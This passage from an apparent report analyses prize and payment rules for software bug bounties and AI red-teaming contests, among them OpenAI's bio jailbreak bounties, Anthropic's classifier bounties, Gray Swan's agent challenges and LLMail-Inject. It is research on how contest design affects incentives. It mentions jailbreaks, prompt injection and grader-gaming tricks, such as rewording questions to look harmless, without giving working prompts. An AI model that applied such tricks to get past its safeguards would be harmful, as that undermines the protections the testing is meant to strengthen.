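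AI has made this problem worse by lowering the cost of writing a plausible report. Sending a report with probability q of earning a reward v is profitable on average if q × v is more than the report costs to produce. If the reward is 500 dollars, a worthless-looking report with a 1 per cent chance of acceptance is worth 5 dollars on average to the sender. Nobody will spend a day writing it for that, but if an AI model can write it for a dollar, sending hundreds of them is profitable. The organiser bears the whole cost of checking them. At 100 dollars per check, a hundred such reports cost 10,000 dollars to check and yield, on average, one flaw worth a 500-dollar reward.

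Junk reports are usually more profitable when there are many small prizes than when there is one large prize, because small prizes have a lower standard. Suppose the organiser offers the same 10,000 dollars as a single reward for a critical flaw, and a junk report has a one in 100,000 chance of passing as critical. The report is then worth 10 cents on average, less than its cost of a dollar. If reviewers are easier to fool and the chance is one in 5,000, the report is worth 2 dollars and is profitable even with the single large reward. Senders do aim for the top rewards. According to LWN, a news site about Linux and free software, Daniel Stenberg, who leads the software project curl, called this "the pipe dream" and the reason every report is labelled "critical".

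The theorem's optimal scheme for DFR noise, equal prizes for everyone but the last-placed entrant, would do even worse without a minimum standard for reports. In an open contest with a budget of 10,000 dollars, a thousand accounts could each enter a report that cost one dollar to produce, and all but one would receive about 10 dollars. More accounts would join until each prize was no larger than the cost of producing a report.

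The problem is smallest where software can check the reports. In the red-teaming competitions described earlier, participants learned at once whether an attack had worked, so a failed attempt took up little of anyone's time. An organiser with a reliable automatic grader can afford many small prizes, but one who needs an expert to read every report also has to budget for the expert's time.

### What filters cost

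Organisers can try to make junk reports unprofitable without changing the prizes, for example by requiring a working demonstration of every flaw. If a demonstration takes 100 dollars' worth of time, the requirement deters a sender whose report is worth 5 dollars, but it also takes the same amount of time from every genuine participant.

A deposit can deter junk reports more selectively. Suppose participants stake 10 dollars on each report and lose it only if the organiser judges the report to be spam. Someone sending junk loses nearly 10 dollars per report on average and stops. A genuine participant whose reports are mistaken for spam one time in twenty loses an average of 50 cents per report. According to Oyama and colleagues, Cantina charges such deposits and refunds them when it rejects a report made in good faith. Deposits are harder to pay for people without an ordinary bank account,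 and identity checks exclude participants in some countries altogether.

Other platforms limit how many reports participants can submit. Immunefi allows new accounts one report every 24 hours until they earn a reward, and Code4rena bases its limits on a participant's record. The bounty programme of Node.js, a widely used programming tool, stopped accepting reports from people with no record. These rules restrict newcomers most, including skilled ones.

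Strict rules can also lead reviewers to reject real findings. Oyama and colleagues describe a case in which the security firm GitGuardian reported leaked private keys. The reviewers wanted proof that an attacker could exploit the keys, which would have required GitGuardian to carry out an attack, and they closed the reports without payment.

### A model of anti-spam rules

Oyama and colleagues ask whether a vendor gains when a platform makes participation more costly. They extend the model of Gal-Or and colleagues, in which ethical hackers and attackers race to find the same severe flaws. An ethical hacker joins the platform if the expected reward covers the costs of searching and complying with the rules. Attackers don't use the platform, so they have no compliance costs.

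Stricter rules therefore reduce the number of participants who search, so attackers win more of the races and the vendor suffers more damage. But the vendor also has fewer reports to check. Which effect is larger depends on the triage burden, the cost of handling the reports that one unit of search effort produces.

In the base case, the rules reduce the number of expert participants from 25.8 to 8.8 if the vendor keeps its bounty the same. The table shows the resulting change in the vendor's total cost, in the model's units. The last column is for a vendor that sets a new bounty after the rules change.

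| Triage burden | Bounty unchanged | Bounty re-set |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | +1.18 | +0.92 |
| 0.2 | +0.06 | +0.44 |
| 0.4 | −1.05 | 0 |
| 0.6 | −2.17 | 0 |

If the bounty stays the same, the rules hurt the vendor when the triage burden is below about 0.21 and help it when the burden is higher. A vendor that re-sets its bounty never gains from the rules at these values, because if it wants fewer participants it can offer less money, which saves on rewards as well as on checking. Above a burden of about 0.30, its best bounty is so low that nobody takes part, with or without the rules.

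The threshold rises with the damage a breach would cause, from 0.12 at 10 units of damage to 0.21 at the base value of 30 and 0.85 at 100. Vendors that would lose the most from a breach are therefore the least likely to benefit from strict rules.

With fewer rivals, each remaining participant searches harder and is more likely to be the first to find a flaw (2.3 per cent instead of 1.7), but the group as a whole finds less. A platform could easily miss this harm because the success rate per person rises.

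Oyama and colleagues chose their numbers for illustration, and the threshold depends on them. With lower gains for attackers, it ranges from 0.03 to 0.20. A more serious limitation is that the model assumes every report comes from a genuine search, so it leaves out the benefit the rules are meant to provide, which is stopping worthless reports. The model is therefore stronger evidence that deterring skilled people does harm than that anti-spam rules do more harm than good. A filter that removed worthless reports and seldom rejected good ones would save checking time and lose few flaws.

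A vendor can still apply one test from the paper to its own records. The rules have certainly helped if the money saved on checking and rewards exceeds the cost of a breach multiplied by the fall in valid severe reports. For example, a vendor that saves 200,000 dollars a year and receives two fewer of these reports has gained if a breach costs less than 100,000 dollars. If a breach costs more, the test is inconclusive, because attackers may not have found the two unreported flaws.

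### Three programmes in 2026

GitHub, which hosts software projects, separated its participants into a public group and an invited one. In May it began requiring a working demonstration of each flaw and, according to a summary on daily.dev, replaced cash with branded merchandise for low-risk findings. In July, GitHub (2026) announced a larger restructuring, citing a growing queue of reports, with more newcomers and faster work by established participants. According to The Hacker News' *GitHub Cuts Public Bug Bounty Payouts, Moves Top Rewards to VIP Tier* (2026), the public reward for a critical flaw fell from $20,000–$30,000 or more to a fixed $10,000. Participants in a permanent, invitation-only tier can earn $30,000 or more.

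The two tiers fit the calculations above fairly well. Lower public rewards make junk reports less profitable, and the chance of an invitation gives newcomers a reason to send few, good reports. But a skilled newcomer earns at most a third as much as an invited researcher for the same critical flaw, and may take it elsewhere. Oyama and colleagues suggest that vendors lose most from such departures when a breach would be very costly, as it probably would be for a company that stores other companies' code.

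Google's bug-bounty programme for open-source software temporarily stopped accepting new reports of product flaws after 1 October, according to TechSpot's *Google pauses bug bounties for open source* (2026). Google said that the "vast majority" of the automated reports it had been receiving were worthless. It made an exception for supply-chain flaws, which can spread to all the software that depends on a project, and promised an update in early 2027. Under the model, a vendor with a heavy triage burden should likewise keep the rewards with the highest stakes and drop the rest.

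The longest record of what happens when a program stops paying for reports comes from curl, a free tool for transferring data. Its maintainers began paying for reports of flaws in April 2019 and stopped at the end of January 2026, a decision Stenberg announced in *The end of the curl bug-bounty* (2026). According to LWN, he had first tried to filter the reports. Participants had to declare on a form whether they had used AI, which worked for three or four reports before people stopped admitting it. Banned users could open a new account the next day. Public shaming helped somewhat, but not enough.

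A few weeks after the bounty ended, Stenberg wrote in *curl security moves again* (2026) that the flood of reports had mostly stopped. He was unsure why, because curl had moved to a different reporting system at the same time. In March the project returned to HackerOne, still without rewards. By April, according to *High-Quality Chaos* (2026), reports were arriving at about twice the 2025 rate, but junk was no longer a problem. According to daily.dev's summary of *High-Quality Chaos*, about 15 or 16 per cent of reports were real vulnerabilities, a return to an earlier level, and nearly all showed signs of AI use.

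This is good evidence that skilled people will look for vulnerabilities in a well-known project without pay. Similarly, a study of HackerOne programmes, cited by Oyama and colleagues, found that the supply of reports responded only weakly to the size of the bounty. The evidence that ending the bounty improved the reports is weaker, because AI tools were getting better during the same months. A less famous project might also attract fewer volunteers, and Stenberg had warned in 2025 that lower rewards would put off some highly skilled participants. Ending the payments also didn't reduce the maintainers' work for long. They had twice as many reports to read as the year before, and most still didn't describe a vulnerability.

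## Reward rules in use

Together, the published payment terms of AI laboratories and competition platforms include most of the rules analysed so far. OpenAI has offered its main reward only to the first person who succeeds, Anthropic pays for partial results, and the platform Gray Swan has combined rank prizes, split pots and races in a single contest.

### OpenAI's biology bounties

OpenAI invites vetted outsiders to look for a universal jailbreak that makes a model answer a fixed list of questions about biological or chemical dangers. OpenAI's *Agent bio bug bounty* (2025) launched one such programme for ChatGPT agent in July 2025. That September, OpenAI's *GPT‑5 bio bug bounty* (2025) offered $25,000 to the first person to get answers to all ten questions with a single prompt, and $10,000 to the first team to do so with several prompts. In April 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program*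 (2026) again offered $25,000 for the first universal jailbreak, but with five questions and no second prize. In both of these rounds, OpenAI could make smaller awards for partial successes, and a non-disclosure agreement covered everything participants found.

In July 2026, OpenAI made the bounty a permanent private programme and doubled the reward to 50,000 dollars. The new terms offer this amount for "a universal jailbreak" and do not mention being first, but they also do not specify whether a second finder would receive it.

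That question may matter more than the size of the reward. The table shows the chance that somebody finds the jailbreak in the earlier example, calculated from the model of Halac and colleagues. The example has ten participants, a 50 per cent chance that a universal jailbreak exists and a cost of 200 dollars for a day's work.

| Reward in dollars | First finder only, successes announced | First finder only, successes secret | Split pot, successes secret | Every finder in full, successes secret |
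|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25,000 | 16.7% | 10.5% | 18.5% | 49.1% |
| 50,000 | 37.5% | 30.9% | 44.5% | 50.0% |

Under the GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 terms, only the first finder is paid, and participants don't know whether someone has already succeeded unless OpenAI told them or closed the programme after a success. In a secret contest like this, doubling the reward nearly triples the chance of a finding. Paying every finder 25,000 dollars raises the chance further, because a rival's success doesn't reduce a participant's reward and each participant keeps searching for up to 20 days. This costs about 42,000 dollars on average, compared with 15,000 for a secret contest that pays the first finder 50,000.

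Rewarding only the first finder works well if participants are confident that a jailbreak exists and learn at once when somebody has won, but poorly if they doubt that one exists and hear nothing about each other.

The shorter list of questions also makes the standard easier to meet. A jailbreak with an independent 90 per cent chance of getting each answer would pass a ten-question test 35 per cent of the time and a five-question test 59 per cent of the time.

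OpenAI's maximum reward is higher for ordinary software flaws. It is now nearly 172,000 dollars for exceptional critical flaws, according to *OpenAI Expands AI Security Testing and Raises Bug Bounties* (Ticong, 2026).

### Anthropic's classifier bounties

Anthropic's first classifier bounty paid up to 15,000 dollars for each report, depending on how many of the ten questions the jailbreak got the model to answer. For most of the programme, participants could submit a report, learn which answers had passed, and try once more. Anthropic paid out 95,000 dollars in total, including almost 3,000 for answering surveys about hours worked.

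Nobody got the model to answer all ten questions, so a single prize for a complete jailbreak would have gone unclaimed. By paying for partial results, Anthropic learned which questions were easiest to get answered and which techniques worked. Participants worked an estimated 4,720 hours and earned an average of about $20 an hour, or between $13 and $29 given the uncertainty about the hours.

Anthropic's current programme pays up to 35,000 dollars, and how payments rise towards that maximum affects how hard people work on the last few questions. Suppose a participant can get answers to seven of eight questions, and another week of work has a 20 per cent chance of adding the eighth. If each answer earns an eighth of the 35,000 dollars, the week is worth 875 dollars on average. If only a complete jailbreak earns anything, the week is worth 7,000 dollars, but a beginner who thinks a complete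 jailbreak is out of reach has no reason to start. Paying 1,000 dollars for each of the first seven answers and 28,000 for the last makes the week worth 5,600 dollars and still gives the beginner a reason to start.

A sliding scale works well if partial jailbreaks are informative and lead towards complete ones, and if people can't raise their scores without getting past the filters. In the first bounty, some of the best reports raised their scores without getting past the filters, by rewording questions to look harmless or drawing out very long answers that happened to satisfy the grader.

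### Gray Swan's 2025 agent challenge

Gray Swan's *UK AISI Agent Red-Teaming Challenge* describes five kinds of prize for the March and April 2025 contest. Participants had to make AI agents misbehave in specified ways, and Gray Swan called each success a break. New tasks appeared in four waves, and a participant could score only once per task on each model.

| What the prize rewarded | Dollars | Rule |
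|---|---|---|
| Most breaks, in a wave or overall | 86,000 | Rank prizes for the top 40, 60 or 100 |
| Every break | 45,000 | Three pools of 15,000, each divided equally among the breaks |
| First to complete a wave on a model | 25,800 | 300 to the first person to succeed at all its tasks |
| Getting models to refuse harmless requests | 10,000 | 500 to each of the top 20 |
| A newcomer's first break | 5,000 | 100 to each of the first 50 |

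Speed had no leaderboard of its own and only broke ties in the rank prizes. It could still decide the top ranks if the best participants all reached the maximum score, which was, for example, 189 breaks in a wave with nine tasks and 21 models.

In a large field, splitting the prize among 100 people can give competitors much the same incentive as winner-take-all. Suppose 2,000 equally able people compete, and the organiser replaces a single prize with 100 equal ones. Under the Gumbel noise that arises in races, the incentive falls by only about 3 per cent, because the top 100 are a twentieth of the field. Under normal noise it falls by 40 per cent, and under Pareto noise it becomes about 50 times as large. If the race model fits, the earlier examples with ten participants therefore exaggerate how much incentive a big competition loses by sharing its prize money.

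The pools for every break are even closer to winner-take-all. If breaks are proportional to effort, each pool is the Tullock contest described earlier, except that the prize is shared instead of awarded to one winner by lottery. Ten equal, risk-neutral participants would each spend 9 per cent of the pool in either case. Only the first 15,000 breaks counted towards a pool, which kept each break worth at least a dollar.

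These pools did little to spread people across targets. Every break in a pool earned the same amount, no matter how many people had managed it. About three quarters of the prize money rewarded the number of breaks, which favoured reusing a technique that worked. Only the prizes for unnecessary refusals required each entry to differ meaningfully from the participant's other entries.

The 300-dollar bounties rewarded depth, but they were small. If a day's work costs 200 dollars, such a bounty is worth pursuing only if the work takes less than a day and a half, even for someone who has no rivals and is certain to succeed. The bounties could reward people for work they were already doing for other prizes, but could hardly pay for a long search.

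According to Gray Swan, 161 of the thousands of participants received cash. If it paid out the full $171,800, they received about $1,070 each on average. One reason so few people were paid is that they had to earn at least $100 across all the prizes, though smaller amounts carried over to future contests.

A mixture like this is reasonable if the organiser wants many breaks, some deep searches and new participants, and doesn't know how luck is distributed. It is less suitable if the organiser needs to know how many different weaknesses there are.

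### Paying more for hard targets

In another contest, with $40,000 in prizes, Gray Swan set aside $3,000 for each of five anonymous models and divided it among the breaks of that model.

| Model's code name | Breaks | Dollars per break |
|---|---|---|
| Electric Bird Mega | 1,723 | 1.74 |
| Lightning Grasshopper Magical | 1,331 | 2.25 |
| Ice Wolf Legendary | 1,312 | 2.29 |
| Steel Shrimp Bold | 1,120 | 2.68 |
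| Paper Salmon Stellar | 271 | 11.07 |

With a single pool of $15,000, every break would have earned $2.61, and participants would have had little reason to attack the model Paper Salmon Stellar. With separate pools, a break of Paper Salmon Stellar earned more than six times as much as a break of Electric Bird Mega.

Separate pools also make the break counts easier to interpret. If participants move between models until an hour of work earns the same on each, they spend about the same total effort on each model. Paper Salmon Stellar would then be about six times as hard to break as Electric Bird Mega. In a contest with a common pool, a low count could mean that few people had tried. The comparison is rough because the contest also paid 500 dollars to each of the 20 people with the most breaks, which drew participants back to the easy models.

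Microsoft used points instead of pools in LLMail-Inject, a contest in which teams attacked an AI email assistant. Each combination of scenario, model and defence formed a level, according to Microsoft's *Announcing the winners of the Adaptive Prompt Injection Challenge LLMail-Inject* (2025). Teams earned bonus points for being among the first to solve a level and for solving levels that few others solved. The second bonus has the same purpose as the duplicate formulas in the audit contests.

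Microsoft's *Announcing the Adaptive Prompt Injection Challenge LLMail-Inject* (2024) lists prizes of 4,000, 3,000, 2,000 and 1,000 dollars for the top four teams. Compared with a single prize, this schedule gives ten equally able teams 13 per cent less incentive under Gumbel noise and twice as much under Pareto noise. It is a sensible compromise if the organiser can't tell which distribution better describes the contest.

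A live scoreboard showed the teams' progress. In a contest with uncertain targets, a scoreboard can discourage people from trying levels that nobody has solved, but here the bonus for rare solutions gave teams a reason to try them. Microsoft could also extend the contest if at least a tenth of the levels had fewer than four successful teams, so it evidently cared about coverage. The scoring is weak because it measures difficulty by the number of teams that succeed. An easy level that few teams try earns as many points as a hard one that many teams try and fail to solve.

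Gray Swan had human judges compare the entries in a small contest at the hacker conference DEF CON. *DEF CON 33* offered four prizes of 250 dollars for the most interesting attacks. Judges can recognise a reworded copy of an idea, which isn't possible by counting breaks, but they can't read tens of thousands of submissions.

### Prizes for short prompts, and the larger contests of 2026

The competition in *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) had a more top-heavy prize schedule. Its seven rank prizes ranged from 8,000 dollars down to 250, and first place received 55 per cent of the 14,600-dollar total. Drugov and Ryvkin's rule of thumb for unknown noise gives first place about 5 per cent in a field of 100. A large first prize suits noise with a rising failure rate, or a search for one outstanding attacker, but it is a poor choice if luck often gives the leader an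 advantage that others cannot overcome.

The competition also paid a 200-dollar bonus per challenge for the shortest successful prompt, and a rival could take the bonus by submitting a shorter one. The bonus keeps people working on a challenge after somebody has solved it, and a short prompt may show which part of an attack makes it succeed. An organiser looking for new weaknesses should spend the money elsewhere, because participants can win the bonus by shortening a familiar kind of attack. They also have a reason to hold back their shortest prompt until just before the deadline, when rivals have no time to beat it.

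Prize money has grown since then. The prompt-injection competition with 464 participants offered 40,000 dollars. Kahn (2026) reports in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* that Gray Swan launched a three-week challenge, Indirect Prompt Injection Black, in October 2026 with 300,000 dollars in prizes. Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection sponsored it. There seems to be no public breakdown of the prizes, so it is unclear how far they favour the leaders.

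The rules on tools and secrecy are clearer. In the 2025 agent challenge, participants had to write their attacks by hand and keep them private until 30 days after the challenge ended. Gray Swan's *Machine-in-the-Middle Challenge* (2025), a $100,000 contest in hacking computer networks, also kept solutions secret but let participants use AI agents. In the 2026 challenge, a person must direct each agent, and anyone caught leaving a misbehaving agent unattended faces a ban. Rules that limit automation make participants less likely to all use the same tool and find the same flaws.

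Gray Swan's chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, told Kahn that fewer people are now both able and willing to test leading models, because attacking an agent takes more technical skill than fooling a chatbot. Gray Swan therefore offers beginners' challenges, training certificates and a route to paid private work. A platform that runs contests every few months needs some beginners to return as experts, so it has a reason to spend money on them that the organizer of a single contest may not have.

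### The rules compared

| Programme | Who receives money | Standard | Duplicates | Visibility of successes | Apparent aim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 bounties | First finder | All ten or all five questions | No set reward for later finders | Findings confidential | One universal jailbreak |
| OpenAI's bounty since July 2026 | Whoever finds a universal jailbreak | A predefined challenge | Terms unclear | Findings confidential | One or more universal jailbreaks |
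| Anthropic's first classifier bounty | Each successful report, by questions answered | Half the detail of an unguarded model | Payment per report | Feedback on one's own report | Complete and partial jailbreaks |
| Gray Swan's agent challenge | Top ranks, every break, first finishers, newcomers | A valid break | One score per person, task and model | Leaderboards, methods secret | Many breaks and wide participation |
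| Gray Swan's contest with separate pools | Top 20, every break, fast starters, improving beginners | A valid break | Each break lowers the price for that model | Break counts per model | Attention to every model |
| LLMail-Inject | Top four teams | A solved level | Fewer points for levels that many teams solve | Live scoreboard | Solutions to hard levels |
| *The Attacker Moves Second* | Top seven, shortest prompts | A successful prompt | A shorter prompt takes the bonus | – | Strong and concise attacks |

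Organisers who want one serious jailbreak tend to set a high standard and a large reward, while those who want many breaks set a low standard and divide the money widely. This pattern fits the theory of search better than it fits the failure-rate rule, under which organisers would choose prizes according to how luck is distributed. No programme in the table pays equal prizes to everyone but the last, and none relies on a single prize awarded by rank.

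### What happens when payment changes

Studies of software bounties have examined the size of rewards. In July 2024, Google raised the maximum rewards in its bug bounty program, by up to 200 per cent for the most damaging flaws. Wang and colleagues found that Google then received more high-value reports, partly because experienced participants shifted their attention and partly because skilled newcomers joined.

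Raising rewards may have a much weaker effect elsewhere than in the jailbreak example, where doubling the reward more than doubles the chance of a finding. In *Hacking for Good*, Sridhar and Ng (2021) used HackerOne data to estimate that a 10 per cent increase in rewards brings about 1 to 2 per cent more valid reports. At that rate, doubling a reward would bring 7 to 15 per cent more.

The two results aren't directly comparable. The estimate covers ordinary programmes, where people also search for reputation, practice or enjoyment, while the example assumes that everyone works only for money and is close to giving up. The percentages in the example are therefore a guide to which rule is better rather than a forecast. Google's experience suggests that money influences where skilled people look, even if it has little effect on the total number of reports.

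Both studies concern prices for individual findings, so neither can show whether a fixed budget should go to one person or to several.

According to *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Anthropic changed both the bounty structure and the questions before testing its two-stage filter. The number of serious jailbreaks per query was almost the same as for the previous system. This doesn't show whether the new bounty structure was more effective, because a stronger filter could have offset a more effective bounty, or the effectiveness of both may have stayed the same.

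Instructions can also distort such comparisons. In *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) reviewed 228 red-teaming exercises and methods and found that the instructions differed in 13 ways, including length, examples, definitions of harm and incentives. The incentives ranged from fixed payments and prize money to appeals to contribute to AI safety.

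The researchers then used an AI attacker to test the effect of instructions. Starting from five real templates, they wrote 45 versions and used them to generate 22,500 attacks on five models, keeping the attacker and its method the same. Attacks succeeded more often when the instructions included examples of harm and less often when they explicitly defined harm. Success rates were also higher with either very broad or very specific descriptions of the risk than with descriptions in between.

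Feffer and colleagues didn't vary payment, since the attacker was a program. Their results still matter for comparing prizes, because payment terms usually define what counts as a success. If one contest offers a single prize for a "universal jailbreak" and another pays for each item on a list of harms, their results could differ because of the wording as well as the money.

None of these studies compares winner-take-all with shared prizes among people looking for real flaws. The closest test is still Deck and Kimbrough's laboratory experiment.

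A platform that runs regular contests could compare single and shared prizes by randomly assigning participants to one or the other, with the same models, instructions and total prize money for both groups. The main difficulty is that effort varies widely from person to person. In the prompt-injection competition, the standard deviation of chats per person was at least 2.5 times the average. With that much variation, the platform would need about 2,450 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a 20 per cent difference in effort.

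A trial comparing the two rules would need far fewer people if each person took part in two rounds, one under each rule, with half of them starting under the single prize. If people's activity in the two rounds had a correlation of 0.8, about 490 people would be enough, close to the number who entered the prompt-injection competition.
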